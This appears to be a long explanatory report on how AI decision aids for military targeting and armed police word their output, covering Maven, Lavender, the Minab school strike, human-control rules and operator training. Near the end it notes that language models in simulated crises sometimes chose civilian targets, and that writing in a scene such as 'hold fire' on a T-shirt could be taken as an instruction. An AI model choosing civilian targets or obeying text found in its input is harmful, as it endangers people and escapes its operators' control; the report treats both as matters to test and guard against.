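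The blue boxes are a kind of "hold fire" instruction, and their reliability depends on the list used to generate them. A school missing from the list gets no box, and a user who has learned to look for blue may take the missing box as clearance to fire.

The fullest official account of Maven's part in the war comes from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who testified to a House subcommittee in May. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He says they cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. The two figures presumably cover different steps, and neither shows how long a person looked at any one target.

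In 2024, a targeting officer in the US Army told Bloomberg that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." His rate may not apply to the Iran war, but it shows how fast approval can become when a system presents each target as a proposal that needs only a click.

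### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an air strike hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Ukrainian journalist Калинин, summarising a Bloomberg investigation in *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), reports that at least 123 children died. A UN mission put the total death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

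The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry into the Iran school strike. It opened the investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. The known findings come from officials who spoke to American reporters. The most detailed summary available is *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

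In that account, the United States had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images later showed that its use had changed, and by 2018 brightly coloured walls and a football pitch were visible. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. Officials said some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but as of September it had not publicly accepted responsibility.

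AI's role in the strike is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, but the inquiry has not been published, so no official finding confirms or rejects that. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting and that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both accounts can be true. A person may well have approved the strike, but that would not show whether they had any reason to doubt the target.

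A second dispute is about who should have caught the old data. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, the company that makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that did not exist, which is a less obvious form of automation bias in which people take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

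Changing "recommend strike" to "military site" would have done little here, because the description itself was wrong. A date would have been more useful, and so would a plain statement that nobody had checked the record's age. "Military site, last confirmed ten years ago" is still status information, but it gives the reader a reason to look at a newer picture.

A warning that a record is old looks technically simple. Wood and colleagues note that, according to Palantir, another of its products, MetaConstellation, can notify users when conditions they have defined occur. A rule about a record's age needs only the record's date, so it would have worked even though the analysts' 2019 note was in a separate system. At Kenwood High School, too, the correction existed but did not reach the person who needed it. The gap there was minutes, compared with about seven years at Minab, where the building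 was stationary.

### Two accounts of Lavender

The dispute over Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people on how likely they are to be militants, is mostly about how officers used its output. In interviews published in 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, six Israeli intelligence officers described a list that at one point included as many as 37,000 people in Gaza. They said the army knew that about one identification in ten was wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Responsible Statecraft, relaying the magazine's reporting, describes a few seconds of "rubber-stamping".

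Israel's military gave a different account. It said that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that the person met the conditions of international law and military directives.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military mostly described its rules and the officers described what they did in practice. An army can require an independent examination and still have officers who complete it in 20 seconds. Only six officers spoke, all anonymously, so their experience may not have been typical, but they described their own work in detail. Time-stamped approval records would largely settle the question, and only the military could release them.

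If the officers are right, the check also could not catch any man whom Lavender had wrongly marked. The militant groups' fighters were men, so confirming the target's sex would catch only errors such as linking a woman to a militant's phone. At the reported error rate, 37,000 names would include about 3,700 mistakes. Not everyone on the list became a target, but the human review the officers described offered almost no protection to a man listed by mistake.

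None of this depended on directive wording. People reading Lavender's risk scores can exercise judgement only if they have time and other information to consider.

### Whether approval amounts to control

Congress took up the argument in September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Oliverio reported a warning from the hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. This matters for wording because human approval is what separates a decision aid from an autonomous weapon.

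Suppose a cell reviews 1,000 proposed targets, of which 50 are mistakes. A reviewer who approves everything lets all 50 through. A reviewer who rejects 100 at random looks more sceptical but stops only about five of the mistakes, along with about 95 legitimate targets. Neither reviewer meaningfully controls the outcome. Control requires rejecting a larger share of mistaken targets than of legitimate ones, which signal detection theory describes as a d' above zero. A reviewer's signature or rejection rate alone can't establish this.

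Approvals given without real scrutiny matter more as military use of AI spreads. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes militaries as rapidly bringing AI into life-and-death decisions, including which targets to choose and how much civilian harm to accept. Summers wants governments to redesign oversight and agree in advance which judgements should stay with people. He points to British targeting, where a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A tired officer might wrongly take a target's high place on Maven's list as proof of both.

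Critics sometimes understate the military's case for speed. Stanley recalls analysts who spent sixteen-hour days searching drone video for small anomalies, and people doing that work miss things. He argues that AI can search large amounts of data faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told senators that AI gives an advantage in areas including "targeting cycles", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). A mobile missile launcher may fire and leave within minutes, so a slow decision can also lead to deaths.

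But Stanley's statement gives no error rate and does not mention civilian casualties, so it supports a claim about speed but not about accuracy. The argument also applies much less to buildings. Reviewing each of the first day's roughly 1,000 targets for half an hour would have taken about 500 hours, which 42 analysts could finish in one twelve-hour shift. Stanley says the system has more than 50,000 users. In a planned opening strike, analysts could also review most fixed targets before the war begins. Deciding on such targets in seconds is therefore a staffing choice. At Minab, though, even half an hour would have helped only if the analyst had opened a recent image or had access to the 2019 note.

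### Directing people without an imperative verb

Wood and colleagues point out that decision-support systems can rank courses of action, and that how they frame these options can distort people's judgement of them. In Rovira's targeting simulation, errors in a usually reliable ranked list did more harm than errors in an information display. Although the list contained no commands, a person who needed one answer could take the top option.

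A system's default can have an even stronger effect. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a scale of automation with two neighbouring levels that a crew could easily confuse. At the first, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, while at the second it acts unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The screen could show identical words in both cases. If the crew fails to decide in time on one track in ten, a tenth of real missiles get through at the first level, whereas at the second the system fires at a tenth of the friendly aircraft it has misclassified. The default determines who dies when the crew is too slow, and in the 2003 case of the American pilot it outweighed the ordinary meaning of "ready".

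Quotas affect the threshold. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described constant pressure to produce more targets. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that a person who must approve a thousand recommendations in a day is no longer deliberating. That is surely right for one person, who would have 43 seconds per recommendation in a twelve-hour shift. Ten people sharing the work would have about seven minutes per recommendation, so the number of reviewers matters as much as the number of targets.

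Even with unlimited time for review, a quota can lower the standard of evidence. For example, an aid might give well-calibrated scores to 1,000 possible targets, rating 200 of them 95 per cent likely to be military, 300 of them 85 per cent likely, and 500 of them 60 per cent likely. The targeting cell would start with the highest-rated targets and work down until it met its quota.

| Quota | Lowest score accepted | Wrong targets struck | How much worse a wrongful strike can be than a missed target, if the last strike is to be worthwhile |
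|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 10 | 19 times |
| 500 | 85% | 55 | 5.7 times |
| 1,000 | 60% | 255 | 1.5 times |

Every row assumes the same aid, wording and accuracy. A commander who thinks a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed target should stop after 500, because the remaining scores fall below the 80 per cent threshold. A quota of 1,000 requires the commander to go below that threshold, without anyone having to state a new judgement about how bad a wrongful strike is compared with a missed target.

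Removing the word "recommend" from the screen would not help with this. Listing the targets in random order would reduce the bias toward the first one, but it would also hide which targets are best supported. It would be better to mark the commander's threshold on the ranked list and keep targets below it out of the approval queue. A cell that ran out of targets above the threshold would then have to stop or ask a named person to lower it.

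## What rules on human control require of the wording

None of the main rules on human control over weapons or AI specifies how a machine should word its advice. Several set conditions that would be hard to meet if the advice were worded as a command, but diplomats and officials wrote most of them with autonomous weapons in mind, not decision aids.

### "Control" and "judgment"

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" the following year, as campaigners began to press for a ban on autonomous weapons. The phrase then spread through UN talks that started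 in 2014.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the idea in a 2016 briefing for Article 36. They started from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, isn't exercising control in any real sense. The officer who obeys "fire" in his earpiece is close to the second case. Their conditions for real control included reliable technology, accurate information for the user, time to intervene, and someone who is accountable.

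The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract version in 2018. In their account, a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the reasons that matter to the people in charge of it, and if its results trace back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility. That person doesn't have to be the one holding the weapon.

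"Judgment" is looser than "control" because a commander can exercise it well before anyone fires, for example when deciding to switch a system on. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Britain uses a third phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists three such formulations among Australia's partners and treats them as resting on the same body of law. None of them sets a minimum time for a decision, so a government could call half a second appropriate without contradicting its policy.

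### What the Pentagon's directive covers

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The 2023 text is the latest version known to be public.

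Among the decision aids in service, the directive covers the "recommend fire" indication on Phalanx because it is part of a weapon. It probably doesn't cover Maven, which produces lists of targets but fires nothing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That change would bring Maven's recommendations under the directive's testing and design rules.

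For the weapons it covers, the directive requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators". Its example is an interface that clearly indicates which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. This probably concerns the division of labour, though someone could read it as support for commands, since "fire" indicates an action. A display that met this requirement would have shown the Patriot crew in 2003 that their battery would fire by itself once the launchers were ready.

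Two other provisions affect wording indirectly. One requires "relevant personnel" to be able to explain the technology, but they could be engineers, so giving an operator an unexplained "fire" doesn't necessarily breach the rule. The directive's list of possible causes of failure, which Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes in a critique, includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. A tester could therefore treat a misleading phrase as a cause of weapon failure, just like a faulty sensor.

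The approval process creates an incentive to have a machine order a soldier to fire rather than fire itself. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. A machine that decided to shoot a man and fired would need this approval, while one that made the same decision and ordered a soldier to fire might not, even if the soldier contributed almost nothing to the decision. According to Just Security, a related problem already exists because some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy.

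The directive waives the senior review for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but only if the targets are equipment such as missiles. These systems may fire while an operator watches. The directive has no similar waiver for lethal force against people.

### A revision ordered in June 2026

The January 2023 text was the first major update since 2012, according to *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). Scharre led the working group that drafted the original. President Trump ordered another update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. Public sources don't establish whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

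The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. That standard is sensible for software that runs for months, but nobody can correct a shot after it is fired. In a June letter about the update, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from targeting recommendations.

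The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The relevant sections deal with military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they could apply to decision aids that the directive doesn't cover. But the bill doesn't define what human judgment would look like in practice, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

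### Rules that mention automation bias

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a voluntary set of principles that the United States launched in 2023. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It covers military AI generally, including decision aids. One provision asks governments to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision relies entirely on training and does not address message design.

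The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons went a little further. Its draft text of May 2025 would have governments "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Those measures could include wording. But the group covers weapons that select and engage targets themselves, so its draft mostly doesn't apply when a person approves each shot on a machine's advice, which is when automation bias is most dangerous.

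Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed of these texts. It requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially with systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". That clause covers both information and recommendations, and doesn't favor descriptive wording. A police force that forbade officers to override a command would clearly have trouble complying with Article 14. A force that allowed overrides but left officers half a second to make them would have a better argument from the text, but it's hard to predict how a court would rule.

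The larger difficulty is that the Article might not apply at all. The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes assessing the reliability of evidence and the risk that someone will offend, and a separate entry covers identifying people remotely by their faces or other features. None of these clearly describes a camera that classifies the object in a man's hand. The Act also lists systems used to dispatch emergency services, including the police. In Europe, an alert system that sends patrol cars to a school might therefore count as high-risk, while a system that instructs the officers through an earpiece to fire might not.

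The EU AI Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a remote identification match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement where the requirement would be disproportionate. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU has also moved to postpone the duties for listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

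| Text | Legal force | Decision aids covered | Provision closest to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the US military | Those that are part of a weapon system | Interface must be readily understandable |
| Political Declaration | None | Military ones | Training to reduce automation bias |
| UN expert group's 2025 draft | None | None, unless part of an autonomous weapon | Measures against automation bias |
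| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding once it applies | Some police ones, no exclusively military ones | Awareness of automation bias, ability to override |

### Geneva, November 2026

Governments had a chance to start work on a treaty at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The convention restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

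The largest bloc wanted a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), and nearly 100 countries had backed talks on a binding ban (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). Many of these governments favour a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that people cannot adequately control and regulate the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the conference to include "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

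Russia opposed any negotiations, and the United States also resisted binding rules. China has supported a ban in the past, but its 2022 proposal covered only a narrow category of weapons, defined in part by being impossible to stop once activated.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed its key terms and proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night, the planned "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the other reports agree on the outcome. The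 conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 and did not settle whether it would be binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a significant achievement.

A stronger outcome might have changed little for decision aids. The talks concern weapons that act without a person, whereas an officer still has to act when a decision aid gives the instruction to "fire". Campaigners have started to widen the subject, and the director of Stop Killer Robots complained after the conference about AI "in the targeting cycle". But extending the talks to cover advice would need the agreement of Russia and the United States, so limits on how decision aids instruct operators are more likely to come from national policy or from a treaty negotiated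 outside the convention.

### Whether a command leaves control in name only

An officer who hears "fire" has no time to question the instruction, and it comes without reasons he could assess. If he holds back and somebody dies, a recording will show that he was told to shoot. Critics conclude that the officer's control is only nominal, and that "fire" turns a decision aid into an autonomous weapon whose trigger a human pulls.

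The shortage of time affects every wording, and Taylor's dispatch experiment showed that a hedged description doesn't guarantee human control either. The other two parts of the argument are more specific to directive language.

Reasons matter partly because, under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, soldiers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must presume that he is. The United States never joined that protocol, but its military manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023. "Handgun, 70 per cent" conveys some doubt to the person firing that "fire" leaves out. Designers could apply the presumption themselves by setting a strict cut-off, but they would be applying it to a category of images, whereas the soldier has to apply it to one man. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, similarly distinguishes military aids that improve awareness of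 a situation from those that suggest actions, which he thinks reshape the decision itself.

The blame an officer expects affects how sure he must be before he disobeys the machine. If he expects four times as much trouble for wrongly disobeying as for wrongly obeying, and wants to minimise that trouble, he should obey unless he is more than 80 per cent sure that the machine is wrong. An officer who is 70 per cent sure that he sees a phone would then obey an instruction to shoot. Reversing the penalties would make him disobey whenever he was more than 20 per cent sure of an error, which would waste a good aid. A description such as "handgun" creates some of the same pressure, because a lawyer can ask why the officer ignored it, but he can at least answer that he noticed it and judged that the man wasn't a threat.

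Calling a person who hears a command a mere trigger is an exaggeration, because people can refuse and often do, as airline crews did with collision-avoidance commands. But refusing advice, like approving it in a targeting cell, amounts to control only if people tell wrong advice from right, and people in the face-matching experiment showed little sign of doing that.

People already kill on orders. An artillery crew fires at coordinates without seeing the target or hearing the reasons, and few people think the gun is therefore out of human control. This defeats any argument that human control requires the person at the trigger to make the decision. Someone else in the chain can exercise that control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows.

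With artillery, though, somebody has usually decided on the target. A forward observer saw it or an officer approved it, and the crew can ask them to confirm. When the earpiece says "fire", no person has decided that this particular man should be shot. Engineers and police chiefs chose a cut-off months earlier, without knowing about him. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", and a camera system is not an individual. The comparison therefore supports a machine that passes on a person's decision to fire much more than one that makes the decision itself.

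The third reply is the hardest to answer. If the aid is more accurate than the officer, insisting on his judgement will get people killed. Take the earlier example, in which the officer classifies 84 per cent of people correctly, the aid classifies 90 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 encounters, only the aid is wrong 84 times, only the officer is wrong 144 times, and both are wrong 16 times. An officer who relied on himself would make 160 errors, compared with 100 for one who always obeyed the aid.

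Letting him override the aid can improve on that, but only if he chooses well. If he overrides it in half of the 84 cases where he is right and the aid is wrong, and in a quarter of the 144 where the reverse is true, total errors fall to 94. If he overrides it in half of both, they rise to 130. To reduce errors, he has to override the aid at least 1.7 times as often when it is wrong as when it is right. If the aid is right 99 per cent of the time, that figure rises to about 19, which seems unachievable in half a second. The case for human control as a way of catching errors therefore gets weaker as aids become more accurate.

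People who defend human control for its own sake hold that, however accurate an AI system is, no one should die because of a decision that no human made. Anyone who accepts this has to accept some extra deaths as a result, and it is fair to ask how many.

The arithmetic is also open to a factual objection, because accuracy at telling guns from phones is weak evidence of competence at deciding when to kill. Drinkall tested three language models, all since superseded, on choosing military actions in simulated crises, and each sometimes chose civilian targets. Deference is easier to defend when the machine's task is classification. A soldier who accepts "friend" from a reliable transponder is using a better instrument than his eyes, and he still decides what to do.

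### Who answers for the outcome

If an officer follows a decision aid's mistaken instruction to fire and kills a man holding a phone, the wrong person might be held responsible, or no one might be.

The first is a responsibility gap, a term from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. The officer can claim to have trusted an approved machine, the manufacturer to have built what the police ordered, and the chief to have relied on the test results. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of a gap between legal and moral responsibility, and of a "moral buffer" that weakens people's sense of responsibility. In Salatino's study, Belgian cadets and officers felt slightly less responsible with AI advice, but nobody has run the same test with commands.

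The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the opposite danger a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the accident takes the blame for a system he barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Commands worsen this danger if the officer is the decision-maker under the rules but is trained to obey.

Under international criminal law, most war crimes require intent and knowledge, so a soldier who honestly believed that "fire" referred to an attacker would probably not be guilty of one. The machine is not legally a superior, so its instruction could not excuse him as a superior's order might. But a commander who told his troops to follow the machine has given an order himself and could be held responsible for it if he knew how often the machine was wrong. US law protects military suppliers from many claims over faulty designs if the government approved reasonably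 precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of. In those cases, the government's choice of cut-off matters more than the manufacturer's.

Kahn and colleagues argue that errors with decision aids mostly reflect human failings, unless procedures tell operators to implement the machine's recommendations without critical thinking. A command that people must obey falls under that exception. The fairest rule would probably give an organisation more responsibility for wrong commands the more it requires obedience, and have a named official sign for the cut-off before anyone uses the system. An officer who fires although he can plainly see that the object is a phone should still answer for that himself.

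If an officer ignores a correct "fire" command and the suspect shoots a bystander, the officer has failed to act, and research that Kahn and colleagues cite shows that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A recorded command may remove that leniency, because it makes the inaction look like disobedience. If the officer ignores a correct "hold fire" and kills an unarmed man, the leniency doesn't apply, because he acted, and did so against a warning.

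Past practice offers little guidance. The Vincennes crew acted contrary to the data their combat system had recorded, but the system had given them no command to override. The US Navy punished nobody. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The settlement did not establish what duty an operator has when a machine's information is correct.

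A police department could promise in advance not to discipline an officer for declining to fire when he honestly saw no threat, even if the instruction in his earpiece was "fire". This would remove most of the pressure to obey a wrong "fire", but it would also give up part of the benefit of a right one. A department unwilling to accept that loss would be requiring obedience, even if it called the instruction advice. "Hold fire" needs a different promise, because an officer who overrides it may kill someone. The department could fairly ask him to explain what he saw, and accept "a gun pointed at me" as an answer even if the camera had classified the gun as a phone.

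## How to train operators and test the wording before use

The official who approves an aid's cut-off has to base it on what officers will do when they hear the message, because a mistaken "fire" is far worse than a mistaken prompt to look at somebody's hand. Before anyone uses the aid on the street, officers need to practice with it, including on cases where it is wrong, and somebody has to compare the chosen wording with the alternatives.

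### Setting the alert level

The detector in the graded-alarm example gave phones an average score of 0 and guns an average of 2, so its d' was 2. If p is the share of people who are armed, the best cut-off score for an alert is

x = d'/2 + ln[((1 − p)/p) × (C_FA/C_miss)]/d'

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and C_FA and C_miss are the harm done by a false alarm and by a miss. The cut-off rises when weapons are rarer or false alarms do more harm. The table applies the formula to 1,000 people, 300 of them armed.

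| What the officer does on an alert | How bad a false alarm is | Cut-off | Armed people flagged | Unarmed people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the hand | A quarter as bad as a miss | 0.73 | 269 | 163 |
| Aims at the man | As bad as a miss | 1.42 | 215 | 54 |
| Fires | Four times as bad as a miss | 2.12 | 136 | 12 |

At the cut-off for "fire", the aid flags fewer than half of the armed people. Where only 5 per cent of people are armed, it would flag about 6 of every 50 armed people. A department that bought the aid to stop gunmen would be tempted to lower the cut-off. Lowering it to 1.42 would raise wrongful "fire" messages from 12 to 54.

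The cut-off for "fire" has to be this strict if officers must obey, because the aid's output alone then determines whether they shoot. An alert that only directs attention can have a looser cut-off, since the officer also uses what he sees. "Check his hand" is phrased as a command, but a mistaken one leads only to an unnecessary glance, at least at first. Officers would soon learn that the man is armed about 62 per cent of the time when they hear it, and might start to react as if it meant "gun".

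Designers also have to decide what silence means. An aid may not report a gun because it has identified a phone, can't classify the object, or can't see the hand. A distinct tone could tell the officer that the camera has lost its view. Calling an object "unknown" when the aid can't classify it is risky, given how Kogler's shooters seem to have treated friends with that label. Silence is probably safer for those objects, but only if the aid announces phones, so that officers don't take silence to mean "phone" or "gun".

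A classifier can give a confident score to an image unlike any it was trained on, so engineers can't rely on low scores to flag unfamiliar images. They can add a second check that measures how much an image differs from those in the tests and withholds the label if the difference is too large.

If the aid reports probabilities, engineers can correct an overconfident classifier by dividing the logarithm of its odds by a constant called the temperature. A temperature of 2 lowers a reported probability of 90 per cent to 75. Engineers need a separate correction when weapons become more or less common. In the earlier example of moving from a place where 30 per cent of people are armed to one where 5 per cent are, they would divide the odds of a gun by about 8. This requires a decent local estimate of how many people are armed. Engineers should check both corrections on images they didn't use to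 calculate them.

### Keeping a language model to a short list

A language model can phrase the same finding in many ways, so similar images might produce "he's armed", "possible weapon" or "take the shot". *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than the output deserves, though none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

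The simplest safeguard is to prevent the model from writing the final message. A classifier can produce a code, and a lookup table can match the code to one of a few recordings. If a language model has to interpret the scene, engineers can train it on thousands of examples that end in an approved message, which makes other wordings rare but doesn't rule them out.

Constrained decoding rules out wording that isn't on the approved list. A language model builds its output piece by piece, giving a probability to each possible next piece. The software sets the probability to zero for any piece that would take the output off that list.

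This ensures that the message is approved, but not that it is correct. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60 per cent to "can't tell", 30 per cent to "phone" and 10 per cent to "gun", but the list contains only the last two. The aid will then say "phone", with an apparent probability of 75 per cent. The list therefore needs a "can't tell" option, even if the aid stays silent when that option is selected.

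Testers should run the same images many times, because a model's output can vary. They should also include scenes that contain writing, because a model might treat "hold fire" on a T-shirt as an instruction. They should count wrong messages separately from unapproved ones, since any unapproved message means the constraint on the model's output has a bug.

### Practice with an aid that fails

The best-supported training method is to let people experience the aid's failures, but the benefit is narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students on the simulated space-capsule task described earlier and warned them all that the aid could fail. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half the students. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults, and the researchers gave feedback on which faults each student had detected.

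When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80 per cent of the students who had only had the warning missed it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised with failures. By the second missed fault, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The first group had learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from the training, but the first time an aid fails an officer in the field, someone may be killed. The percentages come from only about ten students in each group.

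When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 per cent of the students followed it, and practice with missed faults made no difference. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the readings they needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the reverse pattern. Practice with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely when the aid was silent.

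An officer who has practised only with false "gun" messages may therefore still relax when the earpiece is quiet. Training needs to include false "gun" and "phone" messages, missed guns and a dead camera, but also plenty of correct messages. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that bad experiences with an aid had stronger effects than good ones, so a course full of failures could teach officers to ignore a system that is usually right.

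### Warnings, checks and experience

Explaining automation bias to people also helps somewhat. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students, working alone or in pairs, did a simplified flying task with an automated monitor. The monitor gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. The students knew that their gauges and map were always right.

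| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the monitor's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check them | 3.31 |
| They must check them, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

The explanation cut these errors by about a third compared with the basic training, or roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. That is a sizeable effect for a short briefing, but the students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. Telling them only that they must check, displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction, and adding a second crew member each had no significant effect. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed.

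In another of Skitka's experiments, students believed that the monitor's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Distrusting an aid in general evidently doesn't ensure that people will catch a particular error, so an officer who tells his trainer that the camera is unreliable may still follow its instructions.

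A longer course didn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the bias, only that a large bias remained afterwards.

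Experience helps more, but it isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. A police pilot programme that went well for a few months could have the same effect.

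*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did a task from their own work. The survey suggests that online volunteers have little reason to review advice properly. The radiologists show that experts can still be badly misled in their own field, but the survey is a good reason to test police aids on police officers.

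Soldiers may also trust an aid too little. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "Black Box Warfare" tested a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's output reduced this aversion. Some of the reluctance may have been moral judgement, because an officer can believe that the aid has identified a target correctly and still refuse to kill the civilians nearby. But if people already reject good advice, a course that only warns them about automation bias could lead them to reject more of it.

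Accountability may also reduce automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, notes that people in flight simulations showed less of this bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that the size of the bias seems to vary with factors including accountability, the task and the interface. A department should therefore assess officers on whether they were right rather than whether they agreed with the aid.

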